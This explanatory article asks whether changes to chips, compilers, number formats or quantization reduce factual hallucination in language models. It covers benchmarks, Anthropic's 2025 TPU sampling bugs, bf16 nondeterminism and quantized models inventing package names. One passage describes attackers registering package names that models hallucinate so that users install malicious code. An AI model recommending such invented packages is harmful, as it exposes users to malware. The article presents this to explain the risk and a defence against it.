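# Can changes to chips or models reduce factual hallucination in language models?

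## What counts as a hallucination, how it is measured and who can change it

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next short piece of text. It can answer questions on almost any subject, but some of its answers are false. Researchers call a false answer a hallucination when it is plausible and stated as fact. The term comes from psychiatry, but here it does not refer to a disturbance of perception. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) adds that the false statements are confident.

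*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of hallucination. In May 2025 the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

The definition depends on both plausibility and confidence. A misspelt word is an error, but it doesn't deceive anyone. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, would not call a wrong date a hallucination if it came with an honest "possibly", because the reader has been warned. Many tests are cruder and count every wrong answer, hedged or not.

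### False about the world, or false to a text

The term also has an older meaning. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) recounts that machine translation researchers first used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then used it for any statement that the document being summarized did not support, even a true one. "Hallucination" came to mean a falsehood about the world only later, when people began asking models questions without supplying a document.

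A factual hallucination is a plausible false statement about the world that a model presents as fact, while a faithfulness error is a statement that departs from a text the model was given, whether or not the statement is true. An answer can therefore be an error in one sense and not in the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a model is given a text that dates Google's founding to 2001 and answers 1998, which is correct but is a faithfulness error. If a model with no documents names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature (it was Jon Fosse), that is a factual hallucination but not a faithfulness error, because the model had no text to depart from.

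Other authors divide the field differently, which makes papers hard to compare. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "faithfulness" to mean following the user's instructions. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows researchers who use "hallucination" only for departures from the evidence a model was supposed to use, and treat factual truth as a separate matter. Liu and colleagues propose that every test specify what counts as the truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Without these details, they point out, a claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has no clear meaning.

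The best-known test of faithfulness is the Hallucination Leaderboard of Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations. The current version uses more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Each model must summarize each article in no more than a fifth of its length, using only information in the article. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The leaderboard reports the percentage of summaries that are hallucinated, excluding refusals. Vectara also publishes an answer rate, because a model could lower its hallucination rate by refusing difficult articles.

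In the first results on the new articles, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, while the much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. This doesn't show that the small model knows more or is safer to question about history, because the prompt forbids the use of internal knowledge. A summary passes if it repeats an article's mistake and ought to fail if it silently corrects it. The judge is also a model and can be wrong. Vectara's *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes the limits of current detectors and proposes a replacement that uses human-labelled examples to help it judge.

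### How a model produces an answer

A question enters the model as a sequence of tokens. The model uses its weights, billions of numbers set during training, to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole calculation for the next token. Raising a setting called temperature gives less probable tokens a better chance of being drawn, while at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token. Services usually also exclude the least likely tokens. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), an engineering report on the company's Claude models, describes a rule called top-p, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to the point where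 their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999.

In an invented example, a model completing "Her birthday is in" gives June a probability of 0.3 and March 0.25, and spreads most of the rest over the other ten months. Sampling will nearly always produce a month, and no step in the generation loop checks whether that month is correct. The resulting sentence will read as smoothly as one about a birthday that appears in a thousand documents.

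The probabilities come from two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The result, called the base model, is a probability distribution over text. The corpus contains examples of what people write but, as OpenAI stresses, no labels that mark statements as true or false. The second stage, post-training, includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards some answers over others. It shapes how the model replies, including whether it ever abstains by saying something like "I don't know". Many models guess instead, in large part because of what both stages reward. The weights do not store facts as a list that an engineer could check. Saying that a model "knows" a fact is shorthand for saying that it reliably answers correctly closed-book, from its weights alone.

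All of this arithmetic uses a limited number of digits. The fp32 format uses 32 bits for each number, which gives about seven significant decimal digits. The bf16 format uses 16 bits and covers nearly the same range of sizes, but with only two or three digits. To save memory and increase speed, developers and serving companies often store a finished model's weights in 8 or 4 bits each, which is called quantization. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software normally stores a scaling factor with each small group of weights. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 400 gigabytes in fp32, 200 in bf16, 100 in 8-bit form and about 50 in 4-bit form.

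Rounding affects an answer most visibly when two tokens have nearly equal scores. Between 8 and 16, the numbers that bf16 can represent are 0.0625 apart, so scores of 12.03 and 12.01 both become 12, while fp32 keeps them distinct. When one token leads by a wide margin, the same rounding has no noticeable effect. If the leading token is the wrong month, fp32 represents its score more precisely, but the answer is still wrong.

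### Who controls what

Four parties contribute to a language model's answer. Claude is a convenient example because Anthropic runs it on three makes of chip and sells it through three channels.

| Party | What it decides | For Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The circuits, the number formats they handle directly, and usually the compiler, which translates the model's program into instructions for the chip | Google (TPU), Nvidia (GPU), Amazon (Trainium) |
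| Model developer | Training data, pretraining, post-training, the tools the model learns to use | Anthropic |
| Serving provider | Which chips run the model, in what number format, with what sampling code | Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI |
| Application developer | Instructions, supplied documents, checks on the output | Any firm that builds a product on Claude |

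One company can hold several of these positions. Google, for example, designs chips, trains the Gemini models and serves both its own models and other developers' models. The division is still useful because it shows what someone in each position can change. Making chips gives a company no control over which facts the weights hold. An application developer usually cannot change the weights or the number format, and has to work with the model's inputs and outputs.

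Retrieval means fetching documents, by web search or from a database, for the model to use in its answer. It fits in more than one row. A model developer can train a model to send search requests itself. A serving provider can attach a search tool to the service it sells, for customers to switch on. An application developer can index a firm's manuals and paste the relevant pages into each prompt. These look alike to the user, but only the first two count as changes below the application layer.

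None of these arrangements adds information to the model's weights. Yona and colleagues therefore treat models that rely on their own parameters separately from models with tools. They add that a model with tools still needs self-knowledge, because it has to determine when to search and how far to rely on the results. Retrieval also makes faithfulness errors possible, because the model can misreport the retrieved text.

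### Counting the errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, provides the most explicit set of measures for closed-book questions. It has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics. The models answer without documents or tools, under instructions that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model sorts the replies into four classes. One question requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The reference answer, 24.8, is classed as correct, 25 as partially correct and 28.0 as incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain, the question counts as not attempted.

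Write *c* for the number of correct answers, *p* for partially correct, *i* for incorrect and *a* for abstentions. Then:

- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate is the number of questions on which the model stated something wrong, divided by the number it did not get right. The net score runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when the model gives as many right answers as wrong ones. Jackson and colleagues called this score the Omniscience Index. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition, uses the name "net score" and keeps the same definitions.

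An invented example shows why one number is not enough. Two models answer the same 1,000 questions, and none of the answers is partially correct.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong | 400 | 50 |
| Declined | 100 | 450 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 400 / 500 = 80% | 50 / 500 = 10% |
| Net score | 10 | 45 |

A ranking by accuracy puts the two level. Yet someone who relies on model A takes in eight times as many falsehoods.

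Real models can come close to this pattern. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its older o4-mini got 24% right, got 75% wrong and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but under the formulas above its hallucination rate is 99%, against 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, and its net score is −51, against −4. OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions, so it reports the hallucination rates as 75% and 26%. The rate for gpt-5-thinking-mini is therefore 26% or 33%, depending on the definition.

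The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a false answer when it lacks the right one, but not how often it lacks the right one. A third model with 900 right, 80 wrong and 20 declined would have a rate of 80 / 100, the same 80% as model A, although it would answer only 8% of the 1,000 questions falsely. The net score has a different weakness. A model that declined every question would score zero, which Jackson and colleagues admit would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they first tested.

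Model B is also an idealized example. It declines 350 questions that model A gets wrong without losing any right answers, which requires a near-perfect ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with a more realistic ability to do this. It had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%.

For longer answers, testers may split each response into separate claims and report the share of claims that are false, or they may report the share of responses with at least one error. If each response makes ten claims and each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, then about 5% of claims are false but about 40% of responses contain an error. Both figures are correct and neither is more honest than the other, but whoever writes a press release can choose which one to report.

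OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports error rates per claim and per response for the same traffic. For o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect and 22.0% of responses had at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The rate per claim fell by about 65% and the rate per response by about 78%, so the size of the improvement depends on the unit. A rate per response also tends to rise with length, because a longer answer contains more claims that could be wrong.

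Comparing a rate per claim, a rate per response and a rate per unanswered question therefore doesn't show which model is more truthful, because the rates have different denominators. Converting one to another requires knowing how many claims each response made, how the errors clustered and how many questions the model answered correctly. The choice of questions matters just as much. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that would be difficult for leading models, so an 80% hallucination rate on them does not mean that four in five everyday answers are false.

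### Three routes to fewer false statements

Go back to model A and its 400 wrong answers. There are three ways in which that number can fall.

Better data or a larger model may add knowledge that turns wrong answers into right ones, and retrieval can also correct answers without changing the weights. If 100 of the 400 wrong answers become right, accuracy rises to 60% and the net score to 30, but the hallucination rate falls only from 80% to 75%.

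The model can instead guess less. If 100 of the wrong answers become "I don't know", accuracy stays at 50% and the net score reaches only 20, but the hallucination rate drops to 60%. This spares the user as many falsehoods as learning 100 more facts would, but gives them fewer correct answers. Anyone who looks at the hallucination rate alone would still prefer this model to the one that learned more facts, which seems the wrong way round. Yona and colleagues argue that most of the progress on closed-book factual questions has come from encoding more facts, and that models have improved much less at recognising the limits of their knowledge. Post-training is the usual way to reduce guessing, so it is mainly the model developer who can make this change.

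The computation can also become more exact. Some of the 400 may be wrong because a faulty compiler or coarse rounding produced a different token from the one the same weights would have produced with careful arithmetic. Fixing this restores the answer the model was trained to give, which helps only where that answer was true. This is the only route that a chip maker can directly influence. It has no typical effect on the three measures, since a faulty calculation can change a right answer, a wrong one or an abstention. To find out how much it matters, an engineer has to run the same weights twice, on different machines or in different number formats, and compare the results.

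## A hardware and compiler fault: Claude on TPUs in 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic ran something close to that experiment by accident. The Claude models were the same as before, but some servers had begun to return noticeably worse answers than others. Complaints started early in the month, but Anthropic could not at first tell them apart from the normal variation in user feedback and opened an investigation only in late August. In its postmortem of 17 September, Anthropic attributed the problem to three overlapping bugs, only two of which involved computation on a chip.

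### Three overlapping bugs

One bug was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming context window of one million tokens (the context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once). The error at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than average. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during this period.

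The other two bugs affected Google's TPUs. On 25 August Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to its TPU servers, and a speed optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A reply to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic undid the change.

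The last bug was in XLA, the compiler for TPUs. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic reversed the change that had triggered the bug, for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

Neither TPU bug affected customers who bought Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The TPUs carried out the wrong instructions, and the postmortem contains no evidence that defective circuits caused silent miscalculations.

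### How the most probable token disappeared

Before Claude's software draws a token, it finds the most probable candidates with an operation called top-k, which returns the *k* highest values in a list. This is difficult on TPUs because the models are too large for one chip. Anthropic splits each model across tens of chips or more, so the software has to sort values held on different chips.

In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that their TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when it should always choose that token. They added a workaround. The cause turned out to be mixed number formats. Claude's code computed the probabilities in bf16, but the TPU's vector processor is built for fp32, so the compiler can speed up a program by converting some operations to fp32. A compiler setting that is on by default permits this. As a result, operations that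 should have identified the same most probable token ran at different precisions and sometimes identified different ones.

A small example shows how that can remove a token. Between 16 and 32, the numbers that bf16 can represent are 0.125 apart, such as 20, 20.125 and 20.25. Suppose the two leading tokens have scores of 20.01 and 20.05. Bf16 rounds both to 20.0, so their order is lost. Fp32 keeps the second token ahead, because its values near 20 are only about 0.000002 apart. Suppose one operation finds the highest score in fp32, 20.05, and the next keeps only tokens whose bf16 score is at least that high. Both tokens have a bf16 score of 20.0, so neither passes. The real code was more complicated, but it had the same flaw, in which operations that are correct individually discard the best candidate when combined.

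The extra precision of fp32 did harm here because only one of the two operations used it, while the other used bf16. If both had used fp32, the second token would have ranked first. If both had used bf16, the scores would have tied and the software would have picked either token. That would hardly have mattered, because a gap of 0.04 between two scores corresponds to probabilities of about 51% and 49% when no other token is in contention.

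On 26 August 2025 Anthropic deployed a rewrite of its sampling code that dealt with this mismatch, and removed the old workaround, which seemed no longer necessary. But the workaround had been hiding a second, worse fault. To save time, the TPU code used an approximate version of top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly but tolerates some mistakes among the least probable ones. Those mistakes should not affect quality. However, for certain model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is the group of requests that a server processes together), the compiled operation returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most probable token.

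The fault was very hard to find because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work perfectly once and fail the next time. The same code gave correct results on ordinary CPUs, which helped Anthropic's engineers show the problem to the Google engineers who had developed the algorithm.

The fault was partly in Google's compiler, but Anthropic could work around it by changing its own serving code, without waiting for Google to fix the compiler. Its engineers found that the exact version of top-k was no longer as slow as it had once been, so they switched to it and moved some more operations to fp32, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

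### Why the tests missed it

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also try the model and release the change to a small group first. None of these checks revealed the degradation that users were describing. Anthropic said this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If a stray token appears in the middle of a calculation but the final answer is still right, a benchmark that grades only the final answer records no error.

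Rare faults are also hard to detect in a noisy score. Suppose a fault affects only 0.8% of answers but makes every one of those answers wrong. A model that normally gets 400 of 500 benchmark questions right would get about three fewer right. Two runs of a model without the fault could easily differ by that much. Anthropic concedes that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Privacy rules were another obstacle, because they limited when engineers could read the conversations that had gone wrong, especially if the user had not submitted them as feedback. The three bugs also produced different symptoms, at different rates, on different platforms, so the reports did not suggest a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better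 distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where a routing error would show up.

### Were the bad answers hallucinations?

Most of the symptoms that Anthropic describes were not factual hallucinations. A Thai word in an English reply or a syntax error is not a plausible false statement about the world. "Degraded responses" is vaguer and could include false statements, but the postmortem gives no factual error rate for any of the bugs, before or after the repairs.

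The top-k fault could still have produced real hallucinations. In a hypothetical case, a model completing "The capital of Australia is" assigns a probability of 0.97 to Canberra and 0.02 to Sydney. If the software drops Canberra from the list of candidates, Sydney becomes by far the most likely choice. The resulting sentence is fluent but false, even though the model's weights held the right answer. Correct arithmetic would eliminate this kind of hallucination.

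It would have much less effect where the most probable answer was already wrong. The repairs therefore restored the Claude that customers had been using in July, including any factual errors its weights produced.

### Variation without any fault

Even when nothing is broken, a language model can give different answers to the same question at temperature zero, because computers round after each addition and so the order of the additions can affect the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The bf16 format can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. If each is added to 1 in turn, the total rounds back down to 1 both times. In fp32, both orders give the same result.

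Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the order changes mainly because the batch size changes. A busy server groups more requests together than a quiet one, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, whether it runs on GPUs, TPUs or CPUs. The paper also shows that a common explanation, that a GPU adds up the results of parallel calculations in whatever order they finish, is mostly wrong. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same result each time, down to the last bit. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how tiny differences in the sums pass from layer to layer and token to token until the model produces a different token.

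Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth, 11 May 1918. They then diverged on his birthplace, with 992 giving "Queens, New York" and eight giving "New York City". The rounding had changed the wording at that point, but both answers are true.

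The variation can also change whether an answer is right. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS paper by Yuan and colleagues, tested four models with seven or eight billion weights on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. Each model ran on two types of Nvidia GPU, with two or four GPUs and three batch sizes, for a total of 12 configurations. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, varied the most. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, its accuracy in bf16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations, and the length of its answers to a given problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens, while both figures were zero in fp32.

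Long reasoning gives a small difference more opportunities to grow. In one pair of answers that Yuan and colleagues compared, the texts diverged where "know" and "have" were the two leading tokens. One run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave them 46.64% and 46.65%, putting "have" narrowly ahead. From there the model was continuing two different texts, which could lead to different answers. Models that answered without long reasoning varied much less. On AIME'24 in bf16, the standard deviation for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 1.71 points.

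Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, kept the GPU fixed and changed only the number format. They compared bf16 with fp16, which also uses 16 bits but keeps about one more decimal digit and covers a narrower range. Depending on the model and the task, between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text. TinyLlama, a small model, produced different text on 59 of 100 mathematics problems. In 30 of those 59, as in the rounding example above, the two leading tokens had exactly equal scores in bf16 where the texts first differed. Where the texts agreed, the leading token was typically ahead by about 5.9, far too much for rounding to reverse.

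Different text often leads to the same result. Du and colleagues ran the programs that Qwen2.5-3B had written for a coding test and found that the two formats' programs either both worked or both failed in 97.6% of cases, although their text was identical in only 26.2%. Results differed more often on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, where changing the format altered whether the same model's final answer was correct for 19% of the problems. Some answers can become correct while others become wrong, so the total score may hardly change.

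The key-value cache is another source of variation. To write each token, a model needs intermediate results for all the tokens before it, which serving software normally stores in a cache instead of recomputing. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but they add numbers in a different order. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared them in fp16 on 700 GSM8K problems, using LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. With three ways of choosing tokens and five random seeds, this produced 31,500 pairs of answers, and the two texts differed in every pair. When they repeated the comparison in fp32 with 600 problems per model, no tokens changed.

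In this study, the cached version got more answers right in eight of nine comparisons, but no version got more than 6.6% right, partly because the experiment cut off every answer at 128 tokens. A difference between 6.6% and 2.0% when most answers failed doesn't show that caching makes a model more truthful. The size of the numerical effect is also unclear. Chodavarapu and Xu use KL divergence to measure how far apart the two sets of token probabilities are, with zero meaning they are identical. It averages more than 10 in the main experiment but only about 0.11 in the fp16 half of the fp32 comparison. Rounding alone is unlikely to explain a value above 10. The larger figure may include many steps at which the two runs were already continuing different texts. The smaller fp32 comparison is better evidence about the arithmetic, and it supports the claim that fp32 removes the difference.

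### Repeatable answers and true ones

The results of Yuan and colleagues don't support running models in fp32 to reduce mistakes. The following table shows how many of the 30 AIME'24 problems DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved on A100 GPUs at temperature zero.

| GPUs | Batch size | Correct in fp32 | Correct in bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| 2 | 16 | 13 | 14 |
| 2 | 32 | 13 | 11 |
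| 4 | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 16 | 13 | 16 |
| 4 | 32 | 13 | 14 |

In fp32 the model wrote the same text every time, so it always got the same 17 of the 30 problems wrong. In bf16 it averaged 13.7 correct answers, against 13 in fp32, but thirty problems are too few to show that bf16 is better, and there is no good reason why it should be. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the averages over the same six configurations were 86.8% in fp32 and 86.7% in bf16. The bf16 scores ranged from 85.4% to 88.6%, a difference of 16 problems between runs of the same intact weights. That variation would easily hide the three lost answers in the earlier example of a rare fault.

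Average accuracy also barely differed under random sampling. When Yuan and colleagues drew 64 answers to each AIME'24 problem in each configuration, the average accuracy was 54.4% in fp32 and 54.9% in bf16. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) reports that a model's total score on multiple-choice questions barely changed over ten repetitions, even for models that often changed their answers to individual questions.

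These tests mostly cover reasoning and coding, but the mechanism suggests that the same holds for facts. When two candidates are nearly tied, rounding may decide which one the user sees, but it doesn't tend to favour the true one.

The opposite mistake is to trust an answer because it never changes. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested three language models on selecting genes that met a statistical threshold. Repeated queries usually gave identical lists, but some of these lists had no genes in common with the reference list from DESeq2, a statistical program. Getting the same answer five times shows that the system is stable. If the software always picks the top token and the arithmetic is exactly repeatable, asking again gives no further evidence that the answer is correct.

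Exact arithmetic may matter more during training. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the model's answers and another updates its weights, and the two may round differently. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems without correcting for this mismatch, the model's reward collapsed partway through training. Making the arithmetic identical in both programs prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction. The experiment did not measure factual errors.

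Making a model's output repeatable takes extra time or memory. According to Yuan and colleagues, fp32 takes about twice the memory and twice the time of bf16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in bf16 and converts them to fp32 just before each calculation, which uses 34% less memory than full fp32 and is almost as stable. Thinking Machines Lab kept bf16 and rewrote the operations so that the batch size no longer affected the order of addition. All 1,000 Feynman texts then came out identical, but in a separate speed test a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the organisation built on this work in SGLang, its software for serving models.

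Du and colleagues tried a repair that needs less computation. It repeats only the final step of the calculation in fp32, and only when the two leading tokens are less than 0.001 apart. This added less than 4% to the running time and made bf16 and fp16 outputs match for an additional 22 to 36 prompts in every 100 on one type of GPU. The benefit disappeared once the server handled eight or more requests together. Using fp32 for more of the network reduced agreement from 63% to 44%, so here too a partial increase in precision did not always help.

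Engineers value repeatable output mainly because it makes faults visible. If a healthy server always returns the same text for a given prompt, they can treat any other text as a sign of a fault, without waiting for a benchmark score to drop. The Thinking Machines method alone would not have given Anthropic this, because Anthropic runs Claude on three makes of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that the method's rewritten operations still give different results on different types of GPU. The paper's system, ReproFuse, uses only standard arithmetic operations that every type of GPU it covers rounds in the same way.

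## Lower numerical precision and invented package names

The rounding differences between servers and number formats arose while a model was running and did not change its weights. Quantization usually rounds the weights themselves, before anyone uses the model, so a quantized model differs slightly from the original and may have lost some of its information. Serving providers, and people who run models on their own computers, accept this because quantized models are much smaller and faster. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, converted Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has eight billion weights, from 16 bits to 4. The 4-bit versions took up about 70% less space and wrote text 1.5 to 2.4 times as fast on a server's ordinary processors.

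### What rounding does to a weight

To quantize a weight *w*, the software divides it by a number *s*, called the scale, and stores the result rounded to a whole number. Multiplying the stored number by the scale gives an approximation of the weight, *s* × round(*w* / *s*). Four bits can hold whole numbers from −8 to 7, and eight bits can hold those from −128 to 127. In one common 4-bit format that Kurt describes, each group of 32 weights shares one scale.

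Suppose the weights in a group lie between −0.8 and 0.7. With 4 bits, a scale of 0.1 covers that range, and with 8 bits, the scale can be 16 times finer, at 0.00625. Three of the weights then change as follows.

| Original weight | At 8 bits | Error | At 4 bits | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.234 | 0.23125 | 0.00275 | 0.2 | 0.034 |
| −0.57 | −0.56875 | 0.00125 | −0.6 | 0.03 |
| 0.04 | 0.0375 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.04 |

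Each rounding error is at most half a step, which is 0.05 at 4 bits and about 0.003 at 8 bits. The smallest of the three weights rounds to zero at 4 bits. A model can still work with these errors because some are positive and some negative, with an average near zero, so many of them cancel when the model adds up thousands of products.

A single extreme weight does more damage. If one weight in the group were −8, the 4-bit scale would have to grow to 1, and both 0.234 and 0.04 would become 0. Small groups limit the damage to the few weights that share a group with the extreme one. The widely used methods GPTQ, AWQ and bitsandbytes handle such problems differently, so two 4-bit versions of the same model can behave quite differently.

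### Packages that do not exist

A package is ready-made software that programmers download by name and build into their own programs. When a language model replies to a question with a command to install a package, the command implies that the package exists. If the package doesn't exist, the command is a factual hallucination. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues trace package hallucinations to "fact-conflicting errors".

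Unlike most false statements, an invented package name becomes more dangerous when other people know about it. An attacker can look for names that models often invent, register one and fill the package with malicious code. The next person who runs the model's command will install it. Willison (2024) describes on his blog how Bar Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions and noted which invented names came up repeatedly. One was "huggingface-cli", where the correct name was "huggingface[cli]". Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months, some of which may have been automated.

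Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Secure or Suspect?*, asked whether quantization makes models invent more packages. They tested Qwen programming models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, each in its original form and in 8-bit and 4-bit versions made with bitsandbytes. The models had to write commands that install packages for the programming language Go. The prompts came from three sources:

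- 5,435 tasks based on questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. Haque and colleagues started with 10,157 questions and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite them and to filter out those that needed no package.
- 974 tasks from MBPP, a set of Python exercises, which they reworded to suit any language.
- 1,746 descriptions that GPT-4o wrote from a public list of Go packages.

Go packages have web addresses, often on the code-sharing site GitHub. Haque and colleagues sent a network request to the address in each command and counted the package as hallucinated if they could not reach the address. The package hallucination rate is the share of packages named by the model that they counted as hallucinated. The table shows the rates on the Stack Overflow tasks.

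| Weights (billions) | Original | 4 bits | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40.6% | 96.1% | +55.5 |
| 1.5 | 46.2% | 62.9% | +16.8 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 92.1% | +58.8 |
| 7 | 34.0% | 10.2% | −23.8 |
| 14 | 30.5% | 37.1% | +6.6 |

On MBPP, the rate for the smallest model rose from 53.58% to 98.78%, so almost every package it named was missing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 46.43% to 58.76% on the same tasks.

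The effect at 8 bits was much smaller. Haque and colleagues describe a "moderate and consistent increase", but the rate did not rise consistently. On the Stack Overflow tasks, it rose from 40.60% to 43.04% for the smallest model, fell from 46.17% to 44.16% for the 1.5-billion model, and barely changed for the 7-billion model, from 34.00% to 34.06%. On MBPP, the smallest model's rate fell from 53.58% to 49.21%. Later in the paper, they describe the change at 8 bits more fairly, as negligible for every size except 3 billion.

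The 7-billion-parameter model's improvement at 4 bits is odd, and it probably doesn't reflect better knowledge of which packages exist. On the same tasks, the original model named 4,185 packages and the 4-bit version only 1,655, so the two rates are based on quite different sets of answers. On the tasks from the list of Go packages, the model's rate of invented names rose from 50.76% at 8 bits to 60.11% at 4 bits.

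The test for whether a package exists was also crude. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that Go can sometimes download a package from an address they could not reach, so they may have counted some real packages as hallucinated. The test also accepted the placeholder text "your package name" as an existing package because it happened to lead to a reachable address. These faults affect every version of a model and would not by themselves raise a hallucination rate from 54% to 99%.

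A more serious problem is that some of the failures may not have been factual errors. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, 1,372 of the failed names on the Stack Overflow tasks were file paths rather than web addresses. This looks more like a failure to follow the form of the command than a misremembered fact. The very high rates for the smallest models may partly reflect this more general breakdown.

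Haque and colleagues also checked the real packages for known security flaws, which make a recommendation bad advice but not a hallucination. On the Stack Overflow tasks, the share with flaws rose from 12.89% to 19.58% for the 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, but fell from 12.49% to 10.98% for the smallest model.

Someone who serves a model can prevent invented package names without changing its precision. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes software that detects when a model is writing an installation command and allows only tokens that spell a name on an authoritative list. This reduced the package hallucination rate to zero in all five models tested, though the chosen package may still be unsuitable for the task. The method also needs a complete list of valid answers. Package registries can supply one, but nobody has such a list for every question people ask a chatbot.

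### Larger models and ordinary facts

The collapse of a 0.5-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about the much larger models that most people use. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that a Qwen2.5 model of the same size fell from 21.31% correct on maths problems at 8 bits to 12.77% at 4 bits, while the 32-billion-parameter version fell only from 73.08% to 72.67%.

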